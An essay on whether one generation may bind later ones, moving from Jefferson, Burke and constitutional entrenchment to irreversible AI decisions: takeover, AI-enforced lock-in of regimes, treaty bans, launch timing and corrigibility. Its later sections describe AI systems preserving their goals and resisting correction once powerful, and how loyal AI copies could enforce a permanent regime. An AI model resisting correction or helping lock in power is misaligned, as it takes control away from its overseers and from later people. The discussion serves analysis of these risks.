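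Jefferson was right that keeping a law shows people accept it only if they could have changed it without great difficulty. An amendment to the American constitution needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so the 13 smallest, with under 5% of the population, can block one. If they blocked a change that everyone else wanted, it would be strange to say that everyone else had consented to the old rule.

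Burke agreed that society is a contract, but he thought its members couldn't dissolve it at will, as partners in a pepper and coffee business could. Because its purposes take many generations to achieve, he described it as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. This can't be literally true, because unborn people can't agree to anything. *Reciprocity, Boundaries, and Regression*, a critique of the philosopher Alessandro Ferrara's theory of sovereignty across generations, similarly argues that present people can take on duties towards the future but can't oblige future people to do anything in return.

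Burke's idea of society as a partnership between generations gives the living a reason to preserve things for their successors. Paine's argument gives them a much weaker one, because he objected to one generation commanding another. A generation that uses up all the phosphate hasn't commanded later generations to do anything, and they can't reverse the loss the way they could repeal a law.

The French came closest to adopting Paine's principle. The National Convention's *Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen*, which accompanied the constitution of 1793, says in Article 28: "One generation cannot subject to its law the future generations." An earlier draft, a *Declaration of Rights* that editors print among Paine's essays, has nearly the same rule. The rule is awkward because Article 28 is itself a law that one generation laid down for the others. *La «constitución generacional» en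 el pensamiento revolucionario francés* describes how French revolutionaries also argued about whether the people who make a constitution could oblige later generations to renew it at intervals. Voters ratified the 1793 constitution, but the Convention suspended it because of the war and a new one replaced it in 1795, so Article 28 was never tested in practice.

### The argument from consent

The case against binding later people by law can be set out in four steps:

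1. A law has authority over a person only if she has consented to it.
2. People born after a law was made did not consent to it at the time.
3. The law therefore has no authority over them unless they have accepted it since.
4. So an old law binds later people only while they choose to keep it.

The problem is in the first step, because hardly any law meets that standard. Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, shows that even Jefferson's scheme would fail it. Suppose voters renew or reject all their laws every 19 years. A woman who turns 18 the day after a vote will be 37 before she can vote on them. Agmon calls people in her position a "lost generation". People who vote and lose haven't consented either, unless each of them agreed beforehand to accept the result. Voting every four years would shorten the wait, but it would also bring more frequent upheavals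 of the kind Madison feared.

Tacit consent doesn't rescue the scheme. The philosopher Michael Otsuka, who defends a version of Jefferson's view, argues that living in a country shows consent only if everyone has the means to leave and a good choice of other societies to join, and an international body keeps the arrangement fair. Agmon points out that in such a world the votes would be unnecessary, because staying would already show consent. In the actual world, most people can't afford to leave, so staying shows very little about whether they consent.

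This defeats the idea that regular votes could secure everyone's consent to the law, but Jefferson's complaint can rest on a weaker premise, that people should have as much power over their laws as the people who made those laws had. On that premise, the 18-year-old has no complaint about losing a vote or waiting a few years for an election, but she does have one if the founders could adopt a rule by a simple majority and she needs three quarters of the votes to remove it.

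Her complaint doesn't depend on whether the rule is bad. In the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (2016), Iñigo González-Ricoy separates two worries about constitutions that are hard to amend. The first is that they may stop suiting people's circumstances. The second is that people can't live under rules of their own choosing, even if they like every rule they inherit.

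Overlapping generations make both worries less serious for ordinary laws, because control of the laws passes gradually from one generation to the next. Nine years after a vote in Jefferson's imaginary society, about a quarter of the adults would have come of age since the vote, and they could already be campaigning to reverse it alongside people who had voted the other way. Gosseries argues in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* that once the overlap ends, the people who made a law can no longer enforce it themselves. But the overlap doesn't protect people born in 200 years from permanent physical harm.

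### Rules that make choosing possible

Even a generation that wanted to start over would need rules for who may vote and how to count the votes. The political theorist Stephen Holmes argued in "Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy" (1988) that such rules make self-government possible as well as limiting it. Grammar similarly restricts how people combine words, but without it they couldn't say much. People who inherit a working procedure can make decisions without first fighting over how to make them.

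Holmes also noticed that restraining one generation can protect the next. Suppose the founders of a country forbid anyone to abolish elections. They limit what their children may do, but they may save their grandchildren from being born under a dictatorship that the children voted for. This is a serious problem for the fourth step of the argument from consent, because if each generation may do whatever it likes with the laws, one may use that freedom to take it away from later generations. Michael Rose, in another article that the Intergenerational Justice Review summarises, similarly concludes that full self-determination for future generations is self-contradictory.

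Holmes's argument justifies fewer rules than most constitutions contain. Voters need a way to count votes, though not necessarily the one they have, and they don't need an official religion or a limit on borrowing. In August 2011, when most Spaniards were on holiday, politicians drafted a constitutional limit on debt, which Spain's parliament then adopted with little discussion and no referendum. The limit may have been wise, but Spaniards could govern themselves without it.

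### Ulysses and his grandson

Some defenders of constitutions compare them to Ulysses' precaution against the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. He wanted to hear them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Philosophers call it precommitment when a person limits her own later choices because she expects to choose badly.

Jon Elster made the comparison famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but by the time he wrote *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he had come to think that constitutions mostly bind other people. The winners of a political struggle may claim to be restraining themselves when they are really restraining their opponents and successors.

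González-Ricoy gives a more everyday example. A man about to go drinking gives his phone to a friend and asks the friend not to return it if he wants to call his ex-wife. The friend who later refuses to return it isn't taking away the man's freedom, because the man made the rule for himself when he was better able to judge, and he will probably be grateful for it the next morning.

Suppose Ulysses leaves instructions for sailors to tie his grandson to the mast whenever he goes to sea. The grandson may know more about the Sirens than Ulysses did, or may not want to hear them sing. Ulysses may still be right about the danger, but he would have to justify the ropes by their effect on the grandson because, unlike Ulysses, the grandson did not choose to be tied.

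González-Ricoy takes one reply from the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who argues that a good constitution restrains politicians rather than citizens. If the whole public adopts a constitution after long and careful debate, it can stop officials from abandoning its rules to win the next election, and later citizens can still change it after an equally careful debate. González-Ricoy suggests organizing such a debate through a convention of ordinary citizens chosen by lot, a paid holiday for public discussion, and a referendum with a minimum turnout.

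This is a good answer when the founders were in a better position to judge than their successors, but they often weren't. The framers of the American constitution protected the import of slaves and banned any amendment to that protection before 1808. The people who suffered most from the rule had no say in it, and the framers' successors, who were in a better position to judge it, needed the power to change it.

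### How law limits control by the dead

Property law has long limited how far one generation can bind the next, which was Jefferson's question. In countries that follow English law, the rule against perpetuities traditionally voids a gift of property unless it is certain to take effect, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift was made. A woman can leave her farm to her son for life and then to the first of his children to reach 21, but not to her first great-great-grandchild to become a doctor, because that might happen after the time limit.

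The rule still leaves the dead a good deal of control. Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron who died in 1919, ordered that most of his estate stay undivided until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime. That grandchild died in 1989, and his heirs received at least $100 million in 2011. Many governments have loosened the rule. England now allows 125 years, some American states have abolished the limit, and Florida lets certain trusts last for 1,000 years. Owners in these places can bind their heirs for much longer than Jefferson would have let a nation bind its successors.

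Constitutions rarely expire, so the main protection for later generations is the procedure for amending them. Fourteen American states also ask their voters at regular intervals whether to call a constitutional convention. A sunset clause goes further by ending a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, and Jefferson in effect wanted one in every law.

A sunset clause shifts the advantage of deadlock from a law's supporters, who normally only have to block its repeal, to its opponents, who then only have to block its renewal. Madison saw that the factions and delays Jefferson complained of, which can keep a bad law alive, could therefore also end a good one. So sunset clauses are better suited to powers a country could manage without for a while, such as emergency powers of arrest, than to courts or property rights. González-Ricoy rejects them for constitutions because people need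 the basic rules to be stable. He prefers regular conventions, provided that these are inclusive and the public authorises the results.

Climate policy has the opposite problem, because successors who are entirely free may abandon it. The legal scholar Oren Perez explains in Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022) that voters who expect a later government to do so may refuse to make sacrifices now. The British and New Zealand climate acts try to prevent this by creating independent bodies that advise the government and monitor its progress, with regular reviews by parliament. A later government could abolish these bodies or cut their budgets by ordinary means, so the acts bind it mainly through the serious political damage it might suffer for doing so.

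Building something can bind successors more firmly than passing a law. Perez gives the example of a mayor of Providence, Rhode Island, who installed speed bumps around the city. A later mayor could easily cancel a speed limit, but would have to dig up the bumps. Software that carries out an agreement automatically could be even harder to stop. Perez wants people who create such commitments to deliberate more carefully than usual, consider future generations' interests, and include some way to be released from the commitment.

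### When binding is legitimate

Three conditions for legitimate binding emerge from this literature, though each has a serious weakness. One is that later people must be able to undo the decision without excessive hardship, as they can with speed bumps but not with the exhausted phosphate mine. This improves on Paine's test, because a right of repeal that nobody can use in practice doesn't satisfy it.

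A commitment that anyone can easily abandon doesn't protect much. A ban on torture matters most when a majority wants somebody tortured, so it needs to be hard to lift then. No procedure can let later people correct every mistake their predecessors made while preventing them from making their own. Delay is probably the best compromise. Sweden, for example, requires parliament to approve a constitutional change twice, with an election in between. This can stop a change made in panic, but not one that a majority still wants several years later.

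A binding decision should also protect later people's power to choose. In 1997 Chile's Supreme Court overturned the government's approval of an American company's $350 million project to log 270,000 hectares of forest in Tierra del Fuego. The court relied on the constitutional right to live in an environment free from contamination, which it held also protects future generations. Later Chileans can still decide to cut down the forest, whereas the logging project would have taken away their option of keeping an ancient one.

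But people can defend almost any policy in this way. Someone entrenching a debt limit can argue that it leaves later taxpayers free to spend their own money, while an opponent can argue that borrowing to build universities would give them more choices. Whoever entrenches either policy has decided which freedoms later people should value most. Schools face the same problem. Teaching children to question their parents' religion gives them more options, but devout parents may think it makes the faith they value most much harder to choose. The condition is most convincing for things people need whatever they want to choose, such as life, free speech and a vote.

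Finally, the people who make the decision must not benefit at their successors' expense. This is close to Madison's test, and both the Genoese feast and the protection of the slave trade fail it. But Madison would let a generation decide what to buy and make its successors pay for it. A decorator who paints a stranger's house without asking her can't demand payment, even if the house is now worth more. Unborn people can't be asked, and refusing to borrow also makes a decision for them. That is a good reason to let a country borrow to repel an invader, since hardly anyone wants to be born under foreign occupation, but a much weaker reason to let it borrow for a monument.

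The test also doesn't ensure that later people get a fair share. A government could lease a harbour for 99 years, spend nearly all the rent in advance, and leave its successors slightly better off than if nobody had developed the harbour. Its successors would receive more than they gave up, but they could still reasonably ask why the people who signed the lease took almost all the benefit.

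## Choices about AI that later generations could not undo

Some decisions about transformative AI might be impossible for later generations to undo, unlike a bad constitution, which they can amend, ignore or, as a last resort, overthrow. A launch that goes wrong could kill everyone or leave people under rulers or values that nobody can change. A permanent ban on advanced AI would also bind later generations, who might never get the medicine and wealth it could have brought.

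### Extinction leaves nobody to bind

The limits on binding later generations can't be the only limits on what one generation may do to the future. A dictator who abolishes elections wrongs the people who would have voted in them. If he kills everyone instead, there are no later voters for him to wrong, but it would be absurd to conclude that he has done less harm.

Someone who causes human extinction most clearly wrongs the people he kills. They include about two billion children, so extinction deprives part of the next generation of its turn to make decisions. Whether it is also bad that nobody is born afterwards depends on the value of contingent lives. Someone who shares Burke's view of society might add that extinction is a breach of trust, because people planted forests and wrote books for their successors, and a generation that ended humanity would destroy things it was only looking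 after. One can make this objection without holding that the unborn have claims, but it seems to depend on the dead having them, which is no easier to defend.

If humanity died out, another civilisation might eventually take its place. William MacAskill considers this possibility in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would one day build a civilisation if most other mammals survived. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. Together, these figures imply about a 25% chance that our part of the universe would stay empty. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would be perhaps 75% less valuable than it first appears. These figures are guesses, and the prospect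 of a replacement is little comfort to anyone who cares about humanity in particular.

An AI might also take control and leave people alive. Growiec and Prettner expect any takeover to be irreversible, because AI capabilities would keep growing much faster than human ones. The takeover would then bind both the survivors and their descendants.

### How AI could hold people to old decisions

Humans could also use AI to make their own decisions permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that if AI can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, it would be feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They make few claims about whether anyone would want to build them.

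The founders would first have to store their goal without losing any of it. Writing preserves too little, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of embryo research. An AI system could instead learn the founders' wishes in great detail and answer questions about cases they never imagined. Computers make occasional errors, but the institution could keep many copies and go by the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of eleven is wrong less than once in two billion times. Keeping the copies on different continents would protect them from earthquakes and fires.

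The institution would then need someone to carry out its orders. Past regimes depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who could refuse, and on leaders who grew old and died. AI systems could do all these jobs without ageing. They could also watch the population closely enough to stop anyone from building a rival power. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain, and they expected the price to keep falling.

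Finally, the AI systems would have to keep the same goals. This is harder, because they must learn about a changing world, and what they learn might alter those goals. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state. For difficult cases, it could start an unaltered copy of the original system, give it the relevant facts and ask for a ruling. It could also present the arguments to several copies in different orders. If their rulings differed, something other than the founders' goal would be influencing them. The institution could even forbid research into philosophical questions that might change its systems' goals.

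When lawmakers die, their laws depend on living officials, who may stop enforcing them. AI officials loyal to the dead lawmakers would remove that safeguard. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The comparison understates the change, because the AI officials would also command the police.

MacAskill describes other routes to the same result. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with himself and stayed in power indefinitely. Rulers who could design their subjects' preferences wouldn't need to spy on them, because they would sincerely support the regime. People might also lock in their own views, as a religious zealot could by altering his brain so that no evidence would ever weaken his faith. None of this requires a single world government, since two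 countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them forever.

In some of these cases the people in power could change course but never will, so Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by how predictable the future becomes. A feature of the world is locked in once a wide range of possible long-run outcomes has shrunk to a narrow one. They admit that this definition also covers a society that has considered its values at length and is unlikely to change its mind. Such a society isn't binding anybody, however stable it is. Later people are less free if they couldn't act on a change of mind, or if somebody has arranged for them never to change their minds.

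### Whether a lock-in could last

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, which gives some reason to doubt that a regime could make its choices permanent. MacAskill replies that history could be like a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot, and that the main causes of past upheaval may disappear. A regime would face far fewer threats if its leaders didn't die, enemies couldn't invade and nothing important was left to invent.

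The evidence is mixed on how much political change depends on rulers dying. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Most dictators evidently fall for other reasons, so immortality would do little for a ruler who still depended on human supporters, and replacing those supporters with AI would do more to keep the ruler in power.

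Several parts of the argument remain uncertain:

- Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system a chosen goal reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be possible with enough time and effort, partly because a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods.
- Majority votes among copies correct random errors, but they don't correct a flaw that every copy shares.
- In a very different world, it may be unclear whether a new ruling betrays the founders' goal or applies it properly.
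- The institution needs overwhelming military and economic power. It could lose that to aliens, if there are any, or never acquire it in the first place.

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that lock-in could last millions of years on Earth than trillions in space, because a regime that gave up growth and new technology could avoid most surprises. Karnofsky has argued that this century may be the most important in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls lock-in a weak point of his case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. He estimates that the variance in how good the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

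These doubts matter a great deal to anyone who wants to shape the next billion years, but less to the ethics of binding future generations. A regime that lasted 500 years before a copying error or a revolution ended it would still have ruled about 20 generations who never had a chance to change it.

Opposing all lasting arrangements would be a mistake. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to secure basic human rights for a very long time and to stop anyone from locking in something worse. Holmes defends entrenching elections with the same argument, but here the scale is much larger and there is much less chance of correcting a mistake.

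### A ban with no end date

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban superintelligence by treaty, and their book's website has *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Countries that joined would have to stop anyone under their control from developing AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how close developers can safely get to such AI, these countries would also have to stop work that materially advances towards it. An international agency would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors and restrict some kinds of research. Countries that didn't join could not have the chips.

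The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has since outlined a similar agreement in its *Summary* (2026). Members wouldn't have to enforce the ban on other countries themselves, but they would have to help with reasonable enforcement measures, or at least not obstruct them.

Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to guide the transition. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) describes a moratorium on the most powerful systems that would last until experts and policymakers were confident of their safety. Such a ban could at least end once it had served its purpose, but people would still have to agree on which experts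 to trust and how confident they needed to be.

Governments can repeal a treaty, so a ban binds later people less firmly than an AI that enforces its founders' wishes would. But the ban might still never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Leaders could likewise always prefer to launch soon rather than today. He also suggests that each new group of leaders might have its own reasons for delay.

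In his simplest timing model, a change of leaders wouldn't be enough to cause endless delay. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, someone with 60 years left to live wants to launch once it reaches 13%. A successor with the same 60 years left would want to launch at the same level of risk. Even if better medicine had given her 120 years, she would wait only another six years or so, until the risk fell to about 7%. Politics could easily cause endless delay, though. A leader would take the blame for a disastrous launch but probably none for another year of ordinary deaths, so each one might sincerely want the launch to happen soon after she leaves office.

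A ban could also prevent people from getting the evidence they would need to justify lifting it. Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system. If the treaty stops anyone from getting close to building such a system, researchers may never be able to show that one is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that it would be worse to build one and discover that it is unsafe.

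Enforcement would probably have to become stricter over time. Suppose developers need half as much computing power each year to build an equally dangerous system. A limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip after four years, and to a sixty-fourth of a chip after ten. Inspectors would then be searching homes and offices instead of data centres. Restricting research could slow this decline, but would mean policing what scientists study. Under the draft treaty, the agency's director could change the limits immediately if inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council of 15 members approved it, and six votes would be enough if ten members were present. Few emergencies call for larger training runs, so the director would mostly use this power to tighten the limits.

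Bostrom worries that a worldwide enforcement system could lead to global totalitarianism. Such a system would partly resemble the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, which would need enough surveillance to stop anyone from building dangerous weapons or a rival power. But their institution depends on loyal AI officials of roughly human ability, so a ban that kept AI well below that level would deprive its enforcers of the tool most likely to make their rule permanent.

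### The case for keeping the option open

The simplest argument for waiting is that it preserves a choice:

1. Nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone or locks in bad rulers.
2. People who wait can still launch later.
3. They will know more by then and can make a better decision.
4. So we should wait.

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to choose later, with better information. Its size depends on what people could do with that information and on whose lives count.

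Suppose a launch today has a 10% chance of being fatal, and ten years of study would reveal for certain whether it would be. The table uses Bostrom's figures of 40 years of life without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one. The last column also counts a hundred later people for each person now alive, each living 80 years if humanity survives. All figures are expected years of life per person now alive.

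| Choice | Present people only | Present and later people |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,260 | 8,460 |
| Wait ten years, then launch only if it is safe | 993 | 8,993 |
| Wait ten years and repair any fault | 1,099 | 9,099 |

For present people, even a study that showed with certainty whether an AI system was fatal wouldn't be worth a ten-year wait, because about 22% of them would die before it finished. If the study could only reveal a fault and not help to fix it, they shouldn't wait even two months, because learning that the system was fatal would save each of them only the 40 years they already expected to live. If researchers could fix the fault, a wait of a little over four years would be worthwhile. When later people count too, waiting the full ten years is better in both cases, because it prevents an extinction that would keep them from ever living.

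The first premise is true of the disasters that matter most, but not of every step towards them. A company can withdraw a model that behaves badly, and the next release will be safer as a result. The argument applies to the step after which humans could no longer withdraw any model. Growiec and Prettner think developers have to get that step right on the first attempt. But people may not recognise the step beforehand, which is a reason to stop early and also makes it hard to know where to stop.

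The second premise leaves out the roughly 62 million people who die each year while the world waits. Waiting is as irreversible for them as a failed launch would be. Earlier treatment might have reached many of them, though not all. A defender of waiting can correctly answer that these deaths, unlike extinction, leave humanity able to choose again. But this counts the value of that choice to humanity, and people who are dying now will have no part in it.

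Waiting might also become permanent. In the table, later people would lose nothing from this, because they live 80 years with or without AI. But if a successful launch would give them 1,400 years too, a permanent ban would deprive them of about 94% of the life they could have had, which in years is almost as bad as extinction. They would still be alive to change their minds, though, so a ban that might last forever is much less harmful than one that certainly will.

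As for the third premise, later people may know more and still choose worse. A careful company could lose its lead to a reckless one, or a democracy could become a dictatorship. Suppose that ten years of work would eliminate the 10% risk if the present developers stayed in charge, but there is a one-in-five chance that others take over and launch with a 50% risk. The overall risk after waiting would still be 10%. The example is invented, but it shows that an argument for waiting needs to consider who will make the decision as well as what they will know.

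Waiting does not by itself produce better information. If a pause stopped safety research as well as AI development, people in 2036 would know little more about the danger than people in 2026, and fewer of today's patients would still be alive.

### When to stop waiting if all future people count

If future people count as much as present people, their numbers justify almost any delay in launching transformative AI that helps humanity survive. But waiting would eventually become more dangerous than launching, because something else could destroy humanity first. Damon Binder set out a simple model of this in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety from waiting no longer exceeds the other risks that build up in the meantime.

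Suppose that other dangers, such as war or engineered pandemics, have a constant yearly chance λ of ending humanity, and that a successful launch would remove them. If p(t) is the risk from launching after t years, humanity's overall chance of survival is

e^(−λt) × (1 − p(t))

It is worth waiting as long as the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, grows by a larger proportion each year than λ. If safety work reduces p at a constant rate r, people should launch once p has fallen to

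λ / (λ + r)

The table shows the results for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, which makes r about 0.105.

| Yearly chance that something else ends humanity | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 103 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years |

The first row matches an estimate by Toby Ord, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, that natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have about a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying civilisation in a century. The rows further down are for readers who expect war and biotechnology to be more dangerous than asteroids. If the danger were 0.1% a year and deaths continued at the present rate, about 2.3 billion people would die of ordinary causes during the best wait.

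With a yearly danger of 2.5%, the formula gives a wait of about nine years and a 19% risk at launch. Bostrom gets almost the same answer for the average person now alive, who in his model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. His calculation and Binder's have nearly the same form, and they give different dates mainly because a person is much more likely to die in a given year than a species is to go extinct.

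Binder pointed out that, because of this difference, a safety technique could make extinction more likely. Suppose researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk from 25% to 15%. A developer who cares only about personal survival would then have reason to launch, though humanity as a whole should wait for a much lower risk.

The model is a persuasive argument for waiting while safety is improving quickly, but not for launching at a 90% risk once progress stops. Under the model, launching at once would then be the best choice, because other dangers would eventually destroy a humanity that never launched, and a 10% chance of survival is better than none. But if those dangers had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, people could expect another thousand years without a launch. The model assigns no value to those years. It also leaves out futures worse than extinction and the possibility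 that people could make war or pandemics less dangerous in some other way.

### Pauses that somebody has to renew

An end date can stop a ban from becoming permanent. A treaty could pause the largest AI projects for five years, after which the parties would have to vote to renew the pause. Young adults who were children when the pause began would have a say in whether it continued.

Whether the pause continues could depend on the voting rule. Suppose eight members of a 15-member council want to continue the pause and seven want to end it. The pause continues if renewal requires a simple majority, but lapses if renewal requires two thirds. If the pause instead continues unless two thirds vote to end it, it survives even if two of its supporters change sides.

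Repeated votes also favour launching in the long run, because a council can reconsider a decision to wait after five years but may never be able to reverse a launch. The decision would therefore rest with the first council to end the pause, even if every earlier council had voted to wait. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, a pause has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten votes. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that a society with some fixed chance each year of locking into a permanent state will probably do so eventually.

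A treaty could reduce this bias by letting researchers resume work on powerful systems when a pause ends, but requiring a further vote, after independent tests, before any system is launched. Requiring two such votes, a few years apart, would prevent a single unusual council from deciding for everyone. It would also lengthen the wait, and more old and ill people would die before a launch. No rule would be neutral, because each one determines what happens when people can't agree.

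### AI that people can correct

Another proposal is to launch AI systems whose goals people can change afterwards, a property that researchers call corrigibility. If this worked, launching a system would be much more like passing an ordinary law, because later generations could change the system's instructions or switch it off.

The technical difficulty is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist having that goal replaced, since replacement would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. Growiec and Prettner list goal preservation among the aims that a powerful AI would probably develop regardless of what its makers wanted. A system might also accept corrections while it was weak and resist them once it was powerful enough to do so.

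Even a perfectly obedient AI system has to obey somebody, and if only one ruler can instruct and correct it, he becomes harder to remove. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They note that this might take some of the same methods as locking in particular values. For example, people would have to make the voting procedure permanent to keep everything else open to change.

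Suppose the founders instruct the AI to obey a majority of citizens. A century later, a company creates ten billion digital minds that all share its political views, and seeks voting rights for them. If the founders fixed the definition of a citizen, it may exclude minds that deserve a say, but if a majority can change the definition, whoever controls the majority at the right moment can admit enough supporters to stay in power permanently. The founders could require citizens to be independent of one another, but someone would then have to judge whether people raised and taught by the same AI were independent.

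A procedure for correcting earlier choices doesn't have to determine every result, but it does determine who can obtain one. It is still far better than setting the result directly, because the people who design it are more likely to be right that later generations should be able to change their minds than about any particular thing those generations should believe.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. It would then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best before taking any other step that it couldn't undo. Ord calls this period the long reflection.

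While humanity debated its long-term future, a group that was tired of debating might set off to settle other solar systems or redesign its children to share its beliefs, and either could be impossible to reverse. Preventing this would require worldwide enforcement for generations. Finnveden and colleagues observe that even people who want to defer to their successors' conclusions might therefore want to make the conditions for the debate very stable.

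Who takes part and which arguments they hear first could affect the conclusions people reach, unless everyone would come to much the same view after enough thought. Finnveden and colleagues consider such agreement possible, but nobody knows whether it would happen. MacAskill suggests that people who can edit their own minds might end up with views that depend heavily on their first few changes. He also mentions the physicist Max Planck's idea that science usually progresses because older scientists die, rather than because they change their minds. If the same is true of morality, people who never die might debate for centuries without learning much.

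One safeguard would be to let several societies with different customs and ways of making decisions reflect separately. If they reached the same conclusion, that would be some evidence that it didn't depend on any one society's way of deciding. If they disagreed, they could avoid any permanent step that one of them strongly opposed, though this would give each society a veto and so favour existing arrangements. The societies would also have to start reflecting before everyone was learning from AI systems trained by the same few companies.

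A long reflection is better suited to deciding what to do with a successful AI than to deciding whether to risk building one. If people have to finish reflecting before they launch the AI, nearly everyone alive today will die before the decision is made. If they reflect afterwards, while AI keeps the world safe, somebody will already have taken the risk without the benefit of that reflection.
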